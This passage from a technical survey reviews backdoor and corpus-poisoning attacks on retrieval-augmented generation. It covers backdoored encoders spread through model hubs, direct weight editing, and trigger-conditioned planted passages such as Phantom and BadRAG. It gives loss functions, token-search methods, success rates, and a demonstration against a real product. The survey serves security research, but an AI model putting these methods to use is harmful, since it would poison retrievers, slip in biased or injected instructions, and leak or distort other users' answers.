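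The attack by Xu and colleagues doesn't require planting text in the corpus, so it can only use existing articles. These can displace the evidence needed to answer a question, as the one about Pavia Cathedral did, but they can't give the language model a false claim or instruction of the attacker's choosing unless the corpus already contains it.

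## Backdoored embedding models passed on through public model hubs

A developer can end up with a backdoored retriever without training on any poisoned data. Anyone can upload a checkpoint to a public hub such as Hugging Face, and other people download it and build search systems on it. If the weights contain a backdoor, those systems have it too. With an inherited backdoor like this, the attacker either trains the model on poisoned data or edits the weights directly, and the victim only downloads the result. Both Cheng and colleagues and Xu and colleagues assumed this arrangement.

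An attacker can backdoor an encoder without having the money to train a large model. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers both a dishonest company that trains its own encoder and a third party who takes a clean published encoder, adds a backdoor and republishes it. The paper notes that neither attacker can harm a customer who gets the encoder from a trustworthy source.

### The argument for a practical danger

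Most papers on inherited backdoors argue that developers reuse other people's checkpoints without inspecting the weights, and that the backdoor survives whatever they do to adapt the model. If all of this is true, one upload could compromise many systems whose owners the attacker knows nothing about.

Reuse is common. Liu and colleagues counted 4,463 public repositories under the RAG topic on GitHub in June 2026, some with tens of thousands of stars. But the count doesn't show where those projects get their retrievers. A developer who downloads a model from the organisation that trained it is safe unless that organisation is dishonest or someone has broken into its account. A third-party attacker without access to that account has to persuade developers to download a different copy.

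An attacker could plausibly attract developers to a backdoored model by offering one for a specialist field or one with the newest architecture, as Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Apple of Sodom*, describe a better lure, a backdoored model that performs better than the original. They fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model from Google, with a contrastive loss and planted a backdoor in the same run. On a standard test of whether similarity scores agree with human ratings, BERT's own sentence vectors score 49.86 out of 100, and one of the backdoored versions scores 86.09. A developer who compared the two would have good reason to pick the backdoored one.

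Nobody can identify a backdoor by reading a model's weights. Even a small modern embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, has about 596 million of them. Jia and colleagues tried a detector that learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones, and on six image encoders it was right 52% of the time, about the same as random guessing. If an uploader claims to offer an exact copy of a model, a developer can detect any change by comparing the file with the original. This comparison doesn't help when the uploader claims to have improved the model, because the weights are supposed to differ. The researchers make an assumption about how many developers compare the files, but they don't measure it.

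Survival is something that experiments can test, but the results depend on how the attacker put the backdoor in.

### Backdooring an encoder before its use is known

An attacker who publishes a backdoored general-purpose encoder doesn't know which labels its users will need or which documents they will search, but can still choose where the encoder maps triggered inputs in vector space.

Jia and colleagues did this for images. They started from a clean encoder $f$ and trained a backdoored copy $f'$ using unlabelled images $x$, a trigger $t$ (a white square in the corner of the picture) and a reference image $r$ of the kind of object they wanted triggered images to pass for, such as a truck. With $s$ as cosine similarity and each term averaged over the images, the training minimises $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$, where

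$$L_0 = -s\big(f'(x \oplus t),\, f'(r)\big),\quad L_1 = -s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big),\quad L_2 = -s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $x \oplus t$ is the image with the trigger added, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. $L_0$ pulls triggered images towards the reference image, $L_1$ keeps the reference image where the clean encoder put it, and $L_2$ does the same for ordinary images. Jia and colleagues then trained a new classifier on the encoder's output and measured how often it took triggered images for the target class. They repeated the experiment with each term left out:

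| Term left out | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| $L_0$ | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| $L_1$ | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| $L_2$ | 50.08% | 9.09% |

A clean encoder gave 76.14% accuracy. Leaving out $L_2$ ruins both the accuracy and the attack, because the classifier then misclassifies the reference image and gives triggered images the same wrong label.

The attacker has to guess something about how the model will be used. One photograph of a truck gave 99.73% attack success, while two others gave 11.64% and 0.23% because the classifier mislabeled them. Using all three brought success back to 99.24%, so an attacker can guard against a poor choice of photograph with little extra effort.

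The method also worked on laboratory copies of two encoders released by Google and OpenAI, with a success rate of at least 98.93%. Jia and colleagues had no access to the 400 million training pairs for OpenAI's encoder, CLIP, and used a small public image collection instead.

Jia and colleagues tested only image classification, but the same losses would make sense for a retriever, with queries in place of images and the attacker's document in place of the truck. $L_2$ would also help the attacker because it keeps the vectors of clean inputs close to the originals. A developer who swapped in the backdoored model could probably keep using an old index without noticing anything wrong.

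Shen and colleagues did without a reference input. They picked an arbitrary vector $V$ in advance, for example one whose entries are all ones, and trained a language model to produce it whenever the text contained the trigger. A frozen copy of the clean model served as the standard for everything else. If $T_i$ is the output of the model in training at position $i$ of the text, and $T_i'$ is the frozen copy's output, the loss for a triggered text is

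$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(T_0, V) + \sum_{i \neq 0} \mathrm{MSE}(T_i, T_i')$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference. Position 0 is a marker at the start of the text, whose output classifiers usually read. For clean text, the loss pulls every position towards the frozen copy.

The attacker doesn't need to know the user's task, but can't tell which label $V$ will get until the user has trained a classifier. Shen and colleagues therefore planted several triggers with different vectors, hoping to hit several labels.

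If a retriever mapped every triggered query to an arbitrary vector $V$, it would return the same passages each time, whichever happened to lie nearest $V$. The backdoor is more useful to an attacker when a single encoder handles both queries and passages, because a passage containing the trigger is then also mapped to $V$ and matches triggered queries almost perfectly. An attacker could publish the model first and decide later which corpus to plant text in. This follows from the construction, but Shen and colleagues tested the backdoor on classification and finding names in text, not on retrieval.

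### Sentence embeddings and the location of the backdoor

Chen and colleagues moved the idea to sentence embeddings, the kind of vector that dense retrieval uses, and called their attack BadCSE. They inserted one of five rare letter strings into 10% of the training sentences. In the targeted version, each triggered sentence has the same fixed sentence as its correct match. In the untargeted version, training moves the triggered sentence to the exact opposite of its clean vector:

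$$E(q \oplus t) = -E(q)$$

Chen and colleagues tested no retrieval task, but in one, the score of any clean passage $p$ would become $-s(q,p)$. This would reverse the ranking, so the system would return the least relevant passages in the corpus. Their similarity test shows the same reversal. On triggered text, the agreement with human ratings was 85.66 for the clean model and −82.21 for the backdoored one.

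The reported success rate of the targeted version is 97.70%. This is defined as the rank correlation between the model's scores and human-style ratings, with every pair rated 5, not as a share of inputs. A rank correlation is undefined when all the ratings are equal, so the figure is presumably the average similarity between triggered sentences and the target sentence. It still shows that the vectors moved close to the target.

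Chen and colleagues also tested which part of the model contains the backdoor. A model like BERT looks up a starting vector for each word in a table of word embeddings, then passes these vectors through a stack of encoder layers that combine them into one vector for the whole sentence. The researchers built two hybrids, one with the backdoored word table and clean encoder layers, and one with the reverse. They ran 200 sentences through each, with and without the trigger, and plotted the results in two dimensions. The hybrid with the backdoored table behaved like the clean model and the hybrid with the backdoored layers behaved like the backdoored model, so the backdoor is in the encoder layers.

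In BadCSE, the layers have learned to react to an almost normal word vector, so a developer can't remove the backdoor by restoring the original word table. Restoring the table would be a sensible first step against the older attack in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, which replaced the trigger words' vectors with handmade ones. For one example sentence, Chen and colleagues found that the last four of BERT's twelve layers gave the trigger heavy weight when they formed the sentence vector, while the clean model ignored it.

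### Published retrievers that wait for documents

In *Your RAG is Unfair*, Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) applied the inherited backdoor to a retriever of the kind Karpukhin and colleagues designed. Their attack, BiasRAG, aims to make a system produce prejudiced answers about one social group. The attacker uploads a query encoder that looks useful, watches its download figures, and plants documents once people seem to be using it. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) uses BiasRAG as its example of a fairness attack through a backdoor, alongside another attack that only adds biased documents.

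The backdoor activates only when a query contains both a trigger and a mention of the target group. Training pulls these queries towards a list of prejudiced words. It keeps triggered queries about other groups close to their correct documents, and it pushes untriggered queries about the target group away from the prejudiced words. The document encoder stays frozen, as in Clop and Teglia's attack.

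Bagwe and colleagues measured how much more often the answers contained words from the list than those of a clean system. In a text-generation test the rise was 90.05 percentage points for triggered queries about the target group and 6.92 for other groups. They also tried each half of the attack alone:

| Attack | Target group, with trigger | Target group, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents only | 59.20% | 49.28% |
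| Backdoored encoder only | 61.29% | 54.14% |
| Both | 90.05% | 22.02% |

On these figures, the backdoor and the prejudiced documents each make the system prejudiced about the group, with or without the trigger. The trigger makes much difference only when the two are combined. But it is hard to see why adding prejudiced documents to a backdoored system would lower the prejudice in untriggered answers from 54.14% to 22.02%. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

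VenomRACG, a code-retrieval attack by Li and colleagues, also starts with a retriever uploaded as an improved model. Its highest top-five success rate was 51.29%, with ten planted snippets (0.05% of the collection), and the lowest of its six main results was 36.64%. In their text, Li and colleagues attribute the 51.29% result to an attacker who knows the collection, but their results table lists it for an attacker who doesn't.

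VenomRACG probably increased the share of insecure generated code by about 20 percentage points in its best cases. Under the attack, GPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote insecure code in up to about 42% of targeted cases, but with no attack the shares were already 17.56% for GPT-4o and 7.56% for DeepSeek. In one test of the older BadCode attack, the planted snippets reached the top ten for only 0.41% of requests, yet 18.39% of DeepSeek's code was insecure. The snippets can hardly explain that increase from 7.56%, so retraining the retriever or noise in the grading must account for some of it.

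### Editing a retriever's weights directly

The attacks so far need a training run with thousands of examples. Liu and colleagues instead used a list of 100 chosen questions to calculate a change to the model's weights. They borrowed the technique from model editing, which researchers developed to correct single facts in a language model without retraining it.

For each question $q$, the attacker has some malicious passages $m$ and the honest passages $b$ that compete with them. A loss measures how far the malicious ones are from winning:

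$$\ell = \text{average over } m, b \text{ of } \max\big(0,\ \mu - s(q,m) + s(q,b)\big)$$

It reaches zero when every malicious passage beats every honest competitor by at least the margin $\mu$. (Malicious passages that rank low count for more in the average.)

Liu and colleagues edited a single matrix $W$ in each of three late layers. It is the last step of the part of a layer that processes each position of the text separately. When the model reads a question, this matrix receives a vector $k$ and multiplies it by $W$. From the loss, the attacker works out a direction $r$ in which the output should move. The task is then to find a change $\Delta W$ so that $\Delta W k_i \approx r_i$ for every question $i$, while keeping $\Delta W$ small. This is a least-squares problem, the same kind of calculation that fits a line through points, and it has an exact solution. For one question, the solution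 is

$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,k^{\top}}{k\cdot k + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method penalises large changes. The formula shows why the edit leaves most other questions alone. A different question with the internal vector $k'$ has its output moved by

$$\Delta W\,k' = r\,\frac{k\cdot k'}{k\cdot k + \lambda}$$

If $k'$ is at right angles to $k$, the edit has no effect on the other question. If the two are nearly the same, as they might be for a paraphrase, the edit has nearly its full effect. Liu and colleagues measured success on the same 100 questions they had used to compute the edit, so how well it works on paraphrases is unknown. The formula also suggests that an editor could make a true backdoor by choosing a $k$ that many queries share whenever a trigger is present, though their attack doesn't do this.

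Two questions interfere if they have similar $k$ but different $r$. Liu and colleagues put such questions in separate groups, solved each group separately, and removed the parts of the solutions that pointed in opposite directions before adding them up. A short training stage then restored the original rankings for other questions. This stage needs no training data from the model's makers because the attacker can get the rankings by querying the original retriever. The calculation took about 36 minutes for 100 questions on one graphics card, and the edit changed 1.58% of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B's parameters.

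They then gave the top five passages to a language model, Mistral-7B, and counted how often it produced the attacker's answer:

| Dataset | Malicious passages, original retriever | Same passages, edited retriever |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 94% | 96% |
| Natural Questions | 73% | 98% |
| MS MARCO | 47% | 93% |

On HotpotQA the original retriever already returned almost all the malicious passages, so the edit could add little. On MS MARCO the edit nearly doubled the success rate. An attacker who can write to the corpus has an easier option, though. Liu and colleagues also ran the attack by Zou and colleagues, which tailors the passages to an unaltered retriever. On MS MARCO, it placed an average of 4.29 of the five malicious passages per question in the top five, compared with 4.84 for the edit. Editing makes most sense for an attacker who wants the passages to be ordinary text, or who wants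 to promote something already in the corpus.

### Survival under the user's own fine-tuning

A developer who uses a downloaded retriever unchanged keeps the backdoor intact. Others fine-tune the retriever on their own queries and documents. If those queries don't contain the trigger, the training loss doesn't directly penalize the backdoor, but training can still weaken it by changing the weights it depends on. Whether the backdoor survives should therefore depend on which weights the developer changes and by how much.

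| Study | What the user trained | What remained of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | A new classifier on an unchanged image encoder | 95.04% to 99.73% success in the main tests |
| Chen and colleagues | A new classifier on unchanged sentence vectors | 91.2% average success |
| Bagwe and colleagues | The retriever, for 10 or 20 steps | 59.21% and 60.10% success |
| Liu and colleagues | Small add-on matrices in the retriever | 81.5% to 94.3% of the gain |

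Jia and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both left the encoder frozen, so their results can't show whether a backdoor survives changes to it. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe BadCSE as resistant to fine-tuning. Their finding that the backdoor is in the encoder layers could even suggest the opposite. Those layers process every sentence, and full fine-tuning changes them at every step. Training on ordinary text doesn't correct the word table's entry for a rare letter string, because the string never appears in that text. A backdoor in the encoder layers therefore survives replacing the word table but may be more vulnerable to retraining the whole model.

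Shen and colleagues pointed out that people who fine-tune language models usually retrain all the parameters, whereas the image researchers retrained only the last layers. They report that their backdoor carried over to 12 classification datasets and six model families. They measured how many times the trigger had to appear in a text to change the label, so their results can't be compared directly with the percentages in the table. The results are still good evidence that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning for classification. A contrastive loss moves whole vectors relative to each other, so it might disrupt a preset vector more than classification fine-tuning does.

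The test by Bagwe and colleagues did use a retriever, but 10 or 20 steps is very little training. Success rose slightly from 10 to 20 steps for both BiasRAG and the TrojanRAG attack they compared it with, so the runs were probably too short to weaken either attack. The success rate before training is also unclear. If it was 90.05%, their main result, a third of the effect would have disappeared within ten steps. But elsewhere they give 59.20% for the attack with no defence, which would mean that it lost nothing.

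Liu and colleagues ran the most realistic test. They fine-tuned the edited retriever on clean pairs until training converged, leaving out the 100 target questions. On MS MARCO, the average number of malicious passages in the top five fell from 4.84 to 4.29, still far above the original 1.87. But they used LoRA, a popular method that freezes the model's own weights and trains small matrices added to some of them. They added these to the attention weights, while the attack had edited other matrices. The attacker's edits therefore stayed in place and the fine-tuning could only offset their effect, whereas full fine-tuning would have changed the edited weights themselves.

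The evidence that a backdoor survives is therefore strong when developers use the retriever unchanged, and fairly strong when they adapt it with light methods such as LoRA. These studies leave open whether it survives when a user fully retrains the retriever on thousands of new pairs, and they don't show what happens when a user deliberately trains the retriever to remove it.

### Backdoors in the answering model

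Hubs distribute language models as well as retrievers, and a RAG system can inherit a backdoor from either. A backdoored retriever controls which documents reach the language model, and a backdoored language model can misuse the documents it receives. *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) describes an attack designed to make the language model reveal private text the system has retrieved. The attack worked across several models and fine-tuning settings, and it also made existing prompt injection attacks more effective.

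In the *RAGLeak* attack, an emoji trigger barely changes the query's vector, so an attacker can choose what to steal by asking about it. Replacing the retriever with a trusted copy would not stop the leak.

A backdoor that steals text works only if the attacker can send triggered questions and read the answers. A backdoored retriever, however, can harm other users' queries without the attacker ever seeing the results, if the trigger is something those users would naturally type.

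### Evidence from real hubs

Researchers built all the backdoored models described above. The closest any of them came to a real attack was in 2021, when Shen and colleagues uploaded their backdoored language model to Hugging Face, reported it, and received official confirmation of the threat. This showed that an outsider could publish such a model on a major hub. However, they used a general language model rather than a retriever, and the demonstration doesn't show how many people would have used the model.

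A backdoored checkpoint is also different from a model file that contains malicious code. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, can run commands when a user opens the file, so a file can take over a computer even if no one has tampered with its weights. Hubs can scan for such commands, and developers can avoid the risk by using formats that store only numbers. Neither step helps against a backdoored retriever, because the backdoor is in the weights, which are numbers. For the same reason, we can't infer how many of a hub's retrievers have backdoors from a count of its malicious files.

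## Passages that an unaltered retriever selects only for triggered queries

Phantom, the attack by Chaudhari and colleagues, works on a clean retriever, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade people to use a backdoored checkpoint. The attacker needs to plant only one document, which contains instructions for the language model. The retriever normally selects this document only when a query mentions a chosen brand or celebrity.

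### Why a clean retriever can react to a trigger

The worked example in two dimensions showed that a trigger can shift a clean encoder's query vector far enough to change the results. Let $\tau$ be the trigger and $q \oplus \tau$ the query with the trigger added. Adding the trigger changes the score of the attacker's passage $a$ by

$$s(q\oplus\tau,\,a) - s(q,\,a) = E_p(a)\cdot\big(E_q(q\oplus\tau) - E_q(q)\big)$$

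The term in brackets is the shift that the trigger causes. The attacker can't change it, but can write a passage whose vector points in the same direction. Such a passage scores higher on every query that the trigger shifts that way.

### The three parts of Phantom's passage

Chaudhari and colleagues join three pieces of text:

$$a = s_{ret} \oplus s_{gen} \oplus s_{cmd}$$

The passage opens with $s_{ret}$, which serves only to make the retriever select the passage for triggered queries and no others. The string $s_{gen}$ comes just before the command $s_{cmd}$ and consists of tokens (words or fragments of words) that make the language model more likely to obey it. The command is a plain-language instruction, such as to refuse to answer.

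The attacker starts with $s_{ret}$. This takes $n$ sample queries and a second set with the trigger added to each of them. The loss is the passage's average similarity to the clean set minus its average similarity to the triggered set:

$$L_{ret} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(q_i,\,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(q_i\oplus\tau,\,a)$$

Lowering $L_{ret}$ pulls the passage towards triggered queries and away from clean ones. Because each query appears both with and without the trigger, matching its subject raises both sums and does not lower the loss. With the dot product as similarity, the loss reduces to $-E_p(a)\cdot\bar d$, where $\bar d$ is the average shift that the trigger causes in the query embedding.

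The attacker then uses a language model instead of the retriever to find $s_{gen}$, searching for tokens that make the model more likely to begin its answer with an opening the attacker has chosen. Some models follow the command without $s_{gen}$, in which case the attacker can omit it.

### Choosing the words

Training can change a model's weights by tiny amounts, but a passage can only change by whole tokens, and trying every possible replacement would take far too long. Chaudhari and colleagues use HotFlip, a method that estimates the effect of each replacement from the gradient. The encoder looks up a vector $e_t$ for each token $t$ in the passage, and the gradient $\nabla_{e_t} L$ shows how the loss would respond to a small change in that vector. Replacing $t$ with another token $t'$ then changes the loss by about

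$$\Delta L \approx (e_{t'} - e_t)\cdot\nabla_{e_t} L$$

One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every word in the vocabulary. The attacker runs the encoder on the few most promising replacements, keeps one that actually lowers the loss, then repeats the process at another position. The resulting text is usually gibberish. The attacker needs the retriever's weights to compute the gradient.

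Chaudhari and colleagues also tested a simpler passage that repeats the trigger word many times and adds the command. With the triggers "Xbox", "LeBron James" and "Netflix", it did not reach the top five in any run. They explain that a well-trained retriever ranks a passage by its overall meaning, not by the presence of one word. Competition from genuine articles probably matters too, since articles about the Xbox also contain the word and resemble an answer to the question more than a list of repetitions does.

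The search works better when $s_{ret}$ is longer. For the Xbox trigger on Contriever, a 32-token $s_{ret}$ failed to reach the top five for 82.3% of triggered queries, a 64-token one for 56%, and a 128-token one for 4%. At 256 tokens it never failed, but the search took twice as long as at 128.

### How often retrievers returned the passage

Across their experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues used three datasets (MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA), three retrievers, seven language models and thirteen triggers, mostly brands and celebrities. In the main tests, Contriever searched MS MARCO's more than eight million passages and returned five for each query. They tested each trigger on 25 real user queries that already contained it and averaged the results over three runs.

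For the six main triggers, the planted passage reached the top five for 89.3% to 100% of triggered queries. Differences of a few points between triggers mean little with so few test queries, but raising the number to 75 per trigger left the results about the same. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the passage reached the top five for 83.3% to 100% of queries.

The attack was less successful against other retrievers. Against a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, its success rate was 52% for Xbox, 60% for Netflix and 93.3% for LeBron James. Against DPR, the retriever from Karpukhin and colleagues, the rates were 63.3%, 70.7% and 38% respectively, even though the attacker used twice as many tokens.

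### What the language models did with it

The table shows the retrieval results alongside the final answers of four open language models with two to eight billion parameters. In the last three rows, the passage contained an instruction for the model to give a hostile opinion of the brand or person.

| Aim and trigger | Passage in top 5 | Aim met with no attack | Aim met under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
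| Refusal, iPhone | 90.7% | 6.7% to 52.0% | 74.6% to 93.3% |
| Refusal, Netflix | 97.3% | 12.0% to 57.3% | 85.3% to 97.3% |
| Refusal, Spotify | 100% | 16.0% to 57.3% | 66.7% to 100% |
| Hostile opinion, Amazon | 90.7% | 0% | 80.0% to 89.3% |
| Hostile opinion, LeBron James | 96.0% | 0% | 81.3% to 96.0% |
| Hostile opinion, Xbox | 89.3% | 0% | 84.0% to 88.0% |

The refusal figures overstate the attack's effect because some models often refused to answer even without it. Gemma-7B refused 57.3% of the Spotify questions with no attack and 66.7% under attack, so the planted passage added only 9.4 percentage points. The hostile opinions are better evidence, since no model gave one without the attack. For each of those three triggers, the model that gave hostile opinions most often did so nearly every time it received the passage, so when the attack failed on that model, it was usually because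 the retriever had not selected the passage.

Two of the four models, Vicuna-7B and Gemma-7B, needed $s_{gen}$ to reliably give a hostile opinion. It raised the success rate on each by an average of about 38 percentage points. It was harder to make the models obey commands that their safety training most directly opposed. Even after a much longer search for $s_{gen}$, Vicuna-7B insulted the user in only 52% of cases and Llama 3 threatened the user in only 28%, though neither did so without $s_{gen}$. In another test, Llama 3 sent an unrequested email in 64% of cases.

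### Transfer to other models and to a real product

A passage made for one retriever mostly fails on others. The passage that Chaudhari and colleagues optimised for Contriever reached the top five of the fine-tuned Contriever 16% of the time, and never reached the top five of two other retrievers, DPR and ANCE. The attacker therefore has to know or correctly guess which retriever the victim uses. The corpus matters less. A passage made with MS MARCO queries reached the top five on Natural Questions every time, which makes sense if the trigger shifts queries in the same direction whatever their topic.

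The strings aimed at the language model also transferred unevenly. Strings made for Vicuna-7B produced a hostile opinion from Gemma-7B in 28.0% to 62.7% of cases, and strings made for Gemma-7B worked on Vicuna-7B in 22.7% to 46.7%. Llama 3 gave hostile opinions at a high rate with either set of strings, but it also obeyed the command without them, so its results don't show that the strings transfer.

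The researchers attacked commercial models with the command alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 50.7% to 68.0% of triggered queries, and GPT-4 refused 10.7% to 25.3%. Both models are old, so these rates aren't reliable estimates for current ones.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested their attack on a real product, NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, which runs RAG on a user's own graphics card. They knew that its language model was a compressed version of Mistral 7B, but they did not know which retriever it used. They optimised a passage on Contriever and added it to the application's default collection of articles about gaming. A question about the Xbox brought the passage to the top of the results, and the model's answer disparaged the brand as instructed. In a second test, on Enron emails, the trigger was the word "credit", and the model printed the retrieved emails. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA.

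This success is surprising because the same kind of passage never reached the top five results of DPR or ANCE. The application's retriever may resemble Contriever, or its default collection may have contained few competing passages. The two demonstrations show that the attack can work on a finished product with an unknown retriever, but they don't establish a success rate.

### BadRAG's contrastive loss

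Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *BadRAG*, also leave the retriever and the language model alone and assume an attacker who has the retriever's weights. They borrow the contrastive loss from retriever training but swap the roles. The passage takes the query's place, with the triggered query as its correct match and the clean queries as wrong ones:

$$L_{adv} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{s(q_i\oplus\tau,\,a)}}{e^{s(q_i\oplus\tau,\,a)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s(q_j,\,a)}}$$

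This loss is closely related to Phantom's. With a single sample query, it becomes $\log(1 + e^{L_{ret}})$, which increases with $L_{ret}$, so the two losses would rank any set of candidate passages in the same order.

The Phantom and BadRAG losses differ when there are many queries. Phantom's loss weights all clean queries equally, so a passage can score well on average and still be close to a few of them. BadRAG's loss uses exponentials that give the most weight to the clean queries nearest the passage, which are the most likely to retrieve it by mistake. Its gradient also shrinks once the passage is much closer to the triggered query than to the clean ones. BadRAG's loss should therefore be better at separating the passage from clean queries, but the original experiments can't confirm this because the two attacks also differ in the number of passages and in the corpora.

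Both losses compare one passage's scores across different queries and don't include the passages that compete with it. Because a retriever ranks passages by their scores on the same query, the attacker's passage can reach a very low loss and still never enter the top-k.

### One passage for many triggers

Xue and colleagues wanted triggers that covered whole topics. For Donald Trump, they collected 40 related keywords, any of which should activate the attack. Optimising one passage directly for a large group of triggers worked poorly, because the triggers shift query embeddings in different directions and a single passage embedding can't be close to all of them. Using a separate passage for each trigger works better but requires planting many more texts.

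Their compromise has three steps:

1. They optimise one passage for each trigger.
2. They group the passages whose vectors lie close together, using k-means, a standard clustering method.
3. For each group, they start from the passage at its centre and optimise it again for all the triggers in the group.

With ten passages, this reached 98.2% retrieval success, compared with 29.6% for direct optimisation. Even 200 directly optimised passages reached only about 72%.

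The loss in the third step averages $e^{s(q\oplus\tau,a)}$ over the triggers in a group. The highest-scoring trigger dominates this average, so the loss can be low while other triggers in the group still fail. Grouping similar triggers beforehand limits this problem.

### BadRAG's retrieval and answer results

Xue and colleagues tested three retrievers on Natural Questions, MS MARCO and SQuAD. Each cell below gives the share of queries that retrieved at least one planted passage, as a range across the three datasets.

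| Retriever | Clean, top 10 | Triggered, top 1 | Triggered, top 10 | Triggered, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.12% to 0.54% | 98.2% to 99.8% | 99.1% to 100% | 100% |
| DPR | 0.11% to 0.29% | 13.9% to 22.8% | 16.9% to 42.9% | 35.6% to 91.4% |
| ANCE | 0.09% to 0.35% | 16.3% to 63.9% | 29.6% to 81.5% | 41.6% to 97.1% |

The low figures for clean queries show that the attack depends on the trigger. As in the Phantom experiments, Contriever was by far the easiest to attack. It was the only one of the three retrievers trained without labelled pairs.

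DPR and ANCE were each hardest to attack on the dataset that supplied their training pairs, which was Natural Questions for DPR and MS MARCO for ANCE. Chaudhari and colleagues also found that fine-tuning Contriever on MS MARCO made it harder to attack on that dataset. This is probably because training brings queries closer to their correct passages, which raises the score the attacker has to beat. If so, fine-tuning a retriever on clean pairs from the operator's own corpus may also give some protection.

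The attack may look more effective than it would on a larger corpus. Xue and colleagues report that ten planted passages make up 0.04% of the total, which implies a corpus of about 25,000 passages. A corpus that small contains fewer good answers for a planted passage to displace. Phantom was tested under harder conditions, with a single planted document among more than eight million.

Xue and colleagues tested two aims for the final answers, the first of which was to make the language model refuse. Their passages made the retrieved text appear private, so that the model's own safety training led it to decline without being ordered to. GPT-4 refused 71.7% to 74.6% of triggered questions, and its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 92.6% to 19.1%. Claude 3 Opus refused at least 98.1% of triggered questions. Every model refused less than 0.3% of clean questions. With a plain instruction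 to ignore the context, GPT-4 refused only 2.38% of the time, which may partly explain why Phantom's direct command did so much worse on GPT-4.

The other aim was to turn answers about a topic negative. Xue and colleagues planted passages drawn from real but one-sided news articles because they reasoned that models tend not to rely on invented abuse. The share of negative answers from GPT-4 rose from 0.22% to 72.0% for Donald Trump, from 3.01% to 79.2% for TikTok, and from 0% to 29.7% for queries about Chinese people. Ratings of answer quality hardly fell, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything. When the passages were openly hostile, only 4.19% of the answers about Trump were negative.

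### What held up in an independent benchmark

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested both attacks under one protocol. The results depended heavily on how the retriever compared vectors. The table gives the attack success rate on the final answer.

| Attack | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom | 97% | 0% |
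| BadRAG | 72% to 81% | At most 35% |

The benchmark results confirm that both attacks work outside the original papers' experiments when the retriever uses the dot product. But Phantom fails completely when the retriever uses cosine similarity instead, and BadRAG's success rate falls by more than half.

The losses suggest why. The dot product grows with a vector's length, while cosine similarity ignores length. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the trigger moved the query from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.4), a shift of (−0.1, 0.4). Of all passage vectors of length one, the one that points along this shift, about (−0.24, 0.97), has the lowest Phantom loss. It scores only 0.17 on the triggered query, against 0.85 for the right passage, so the retriever would not select it. If the attacker could make the vector six times longer, its score would rise to about 1.0 and the retriever would select it,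 while its score on the clean query would fall to about −1.5. Under cosine similarity, the extra length changes nothing, and the right passage still scores 0.95 against 0.17.

Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions and a token search can't produce every possible vector, so the example only illustrates a tendency. It does raise doubt about Xue and colleagues' claim that their passages don't need unusually long vectors. If length didn't matter, switching to cosine similarity should have weakened BadRAG less. But the switch also changes the scores of the genuine passages, which could also explain the drop, and the benchmark figures alone aren't enough to separate the two effects.

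Zhang and colleagues also adapted AgentPoison, an attack that targets agents and optimises the trigger. The adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on four of five standard datasets. An attacker who designs the trigger can look for one that moves the query's embedding a long way, but ordinary users won't type such a trigger by chance, as they would "Netflix".

Phantom's failure under cosine similarity applies to its particular loss and search method. Ben-Tov and Sharif's concept attacks did better with a stronger search, though these attacks didn't have to keep their passages from being retrieved for other queries.

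It is uncertain how well trigger-conditioned passages work on the retrievers people use in 2026. Contriever, DPR and ANCE all date from 2022 or earlier, and some new research still relies on them. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for poisoned passages on language models as recent as Qwen 3.5, but used Contriever as the retriever. The reproduction of HotFlip mentioned earlier found it weaker against newer retrievers, which gives some reason to expect lower success rates for trigger-conditioned passages too. But that study concerned passages meant for any query, and targeting only triggered queries is easier.

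### Whether to call it a backdoor

Chaudhari and colleagues call Phantom a backdoor poisoning attack. Xue and colleagues describe a "retrieval backdoor" in a system whose models they don't modify. The 2026 detection paper by Chen and colleagues groups both attacks with TrojanRAG as "backdoor variants" of corpus poisoning, although TrojanRAG, unlike them, retrains the retriever.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines a backdoor attack more narrowly, as a kind of data poisoning that hides a trigger in a model's training data. By that definition, Phantom isn't a backdoor attack, because no model trains on its document.

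The argument for the broader use is based on how the whole system behaves. Xue and colleagues treat a RAG system as one function from queries to answers. The language model receives the attacker's passage for triggered queries and genuine passages for all others. Someone who saw only the questions and answers couldn't tell this system from one with a corrupted retriever, and both could pass an accuracy test on clean queries. The corpus also helps determine a RAG system's answers, much as the weights do in a model that answers from memory, so counting changes to the weights as backdoors but not changes to the corpus is somewhat arbitrary.

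Phantom reacts to words that anyone might type, but altered retrievers can too, so natural triggers don't distinguish the two kinds of attack. Xu and colleagues tested one of their backdoors on 90 unmodified questions that contained the trigger word "author". Answer quality, measured by F1, was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retrievers.

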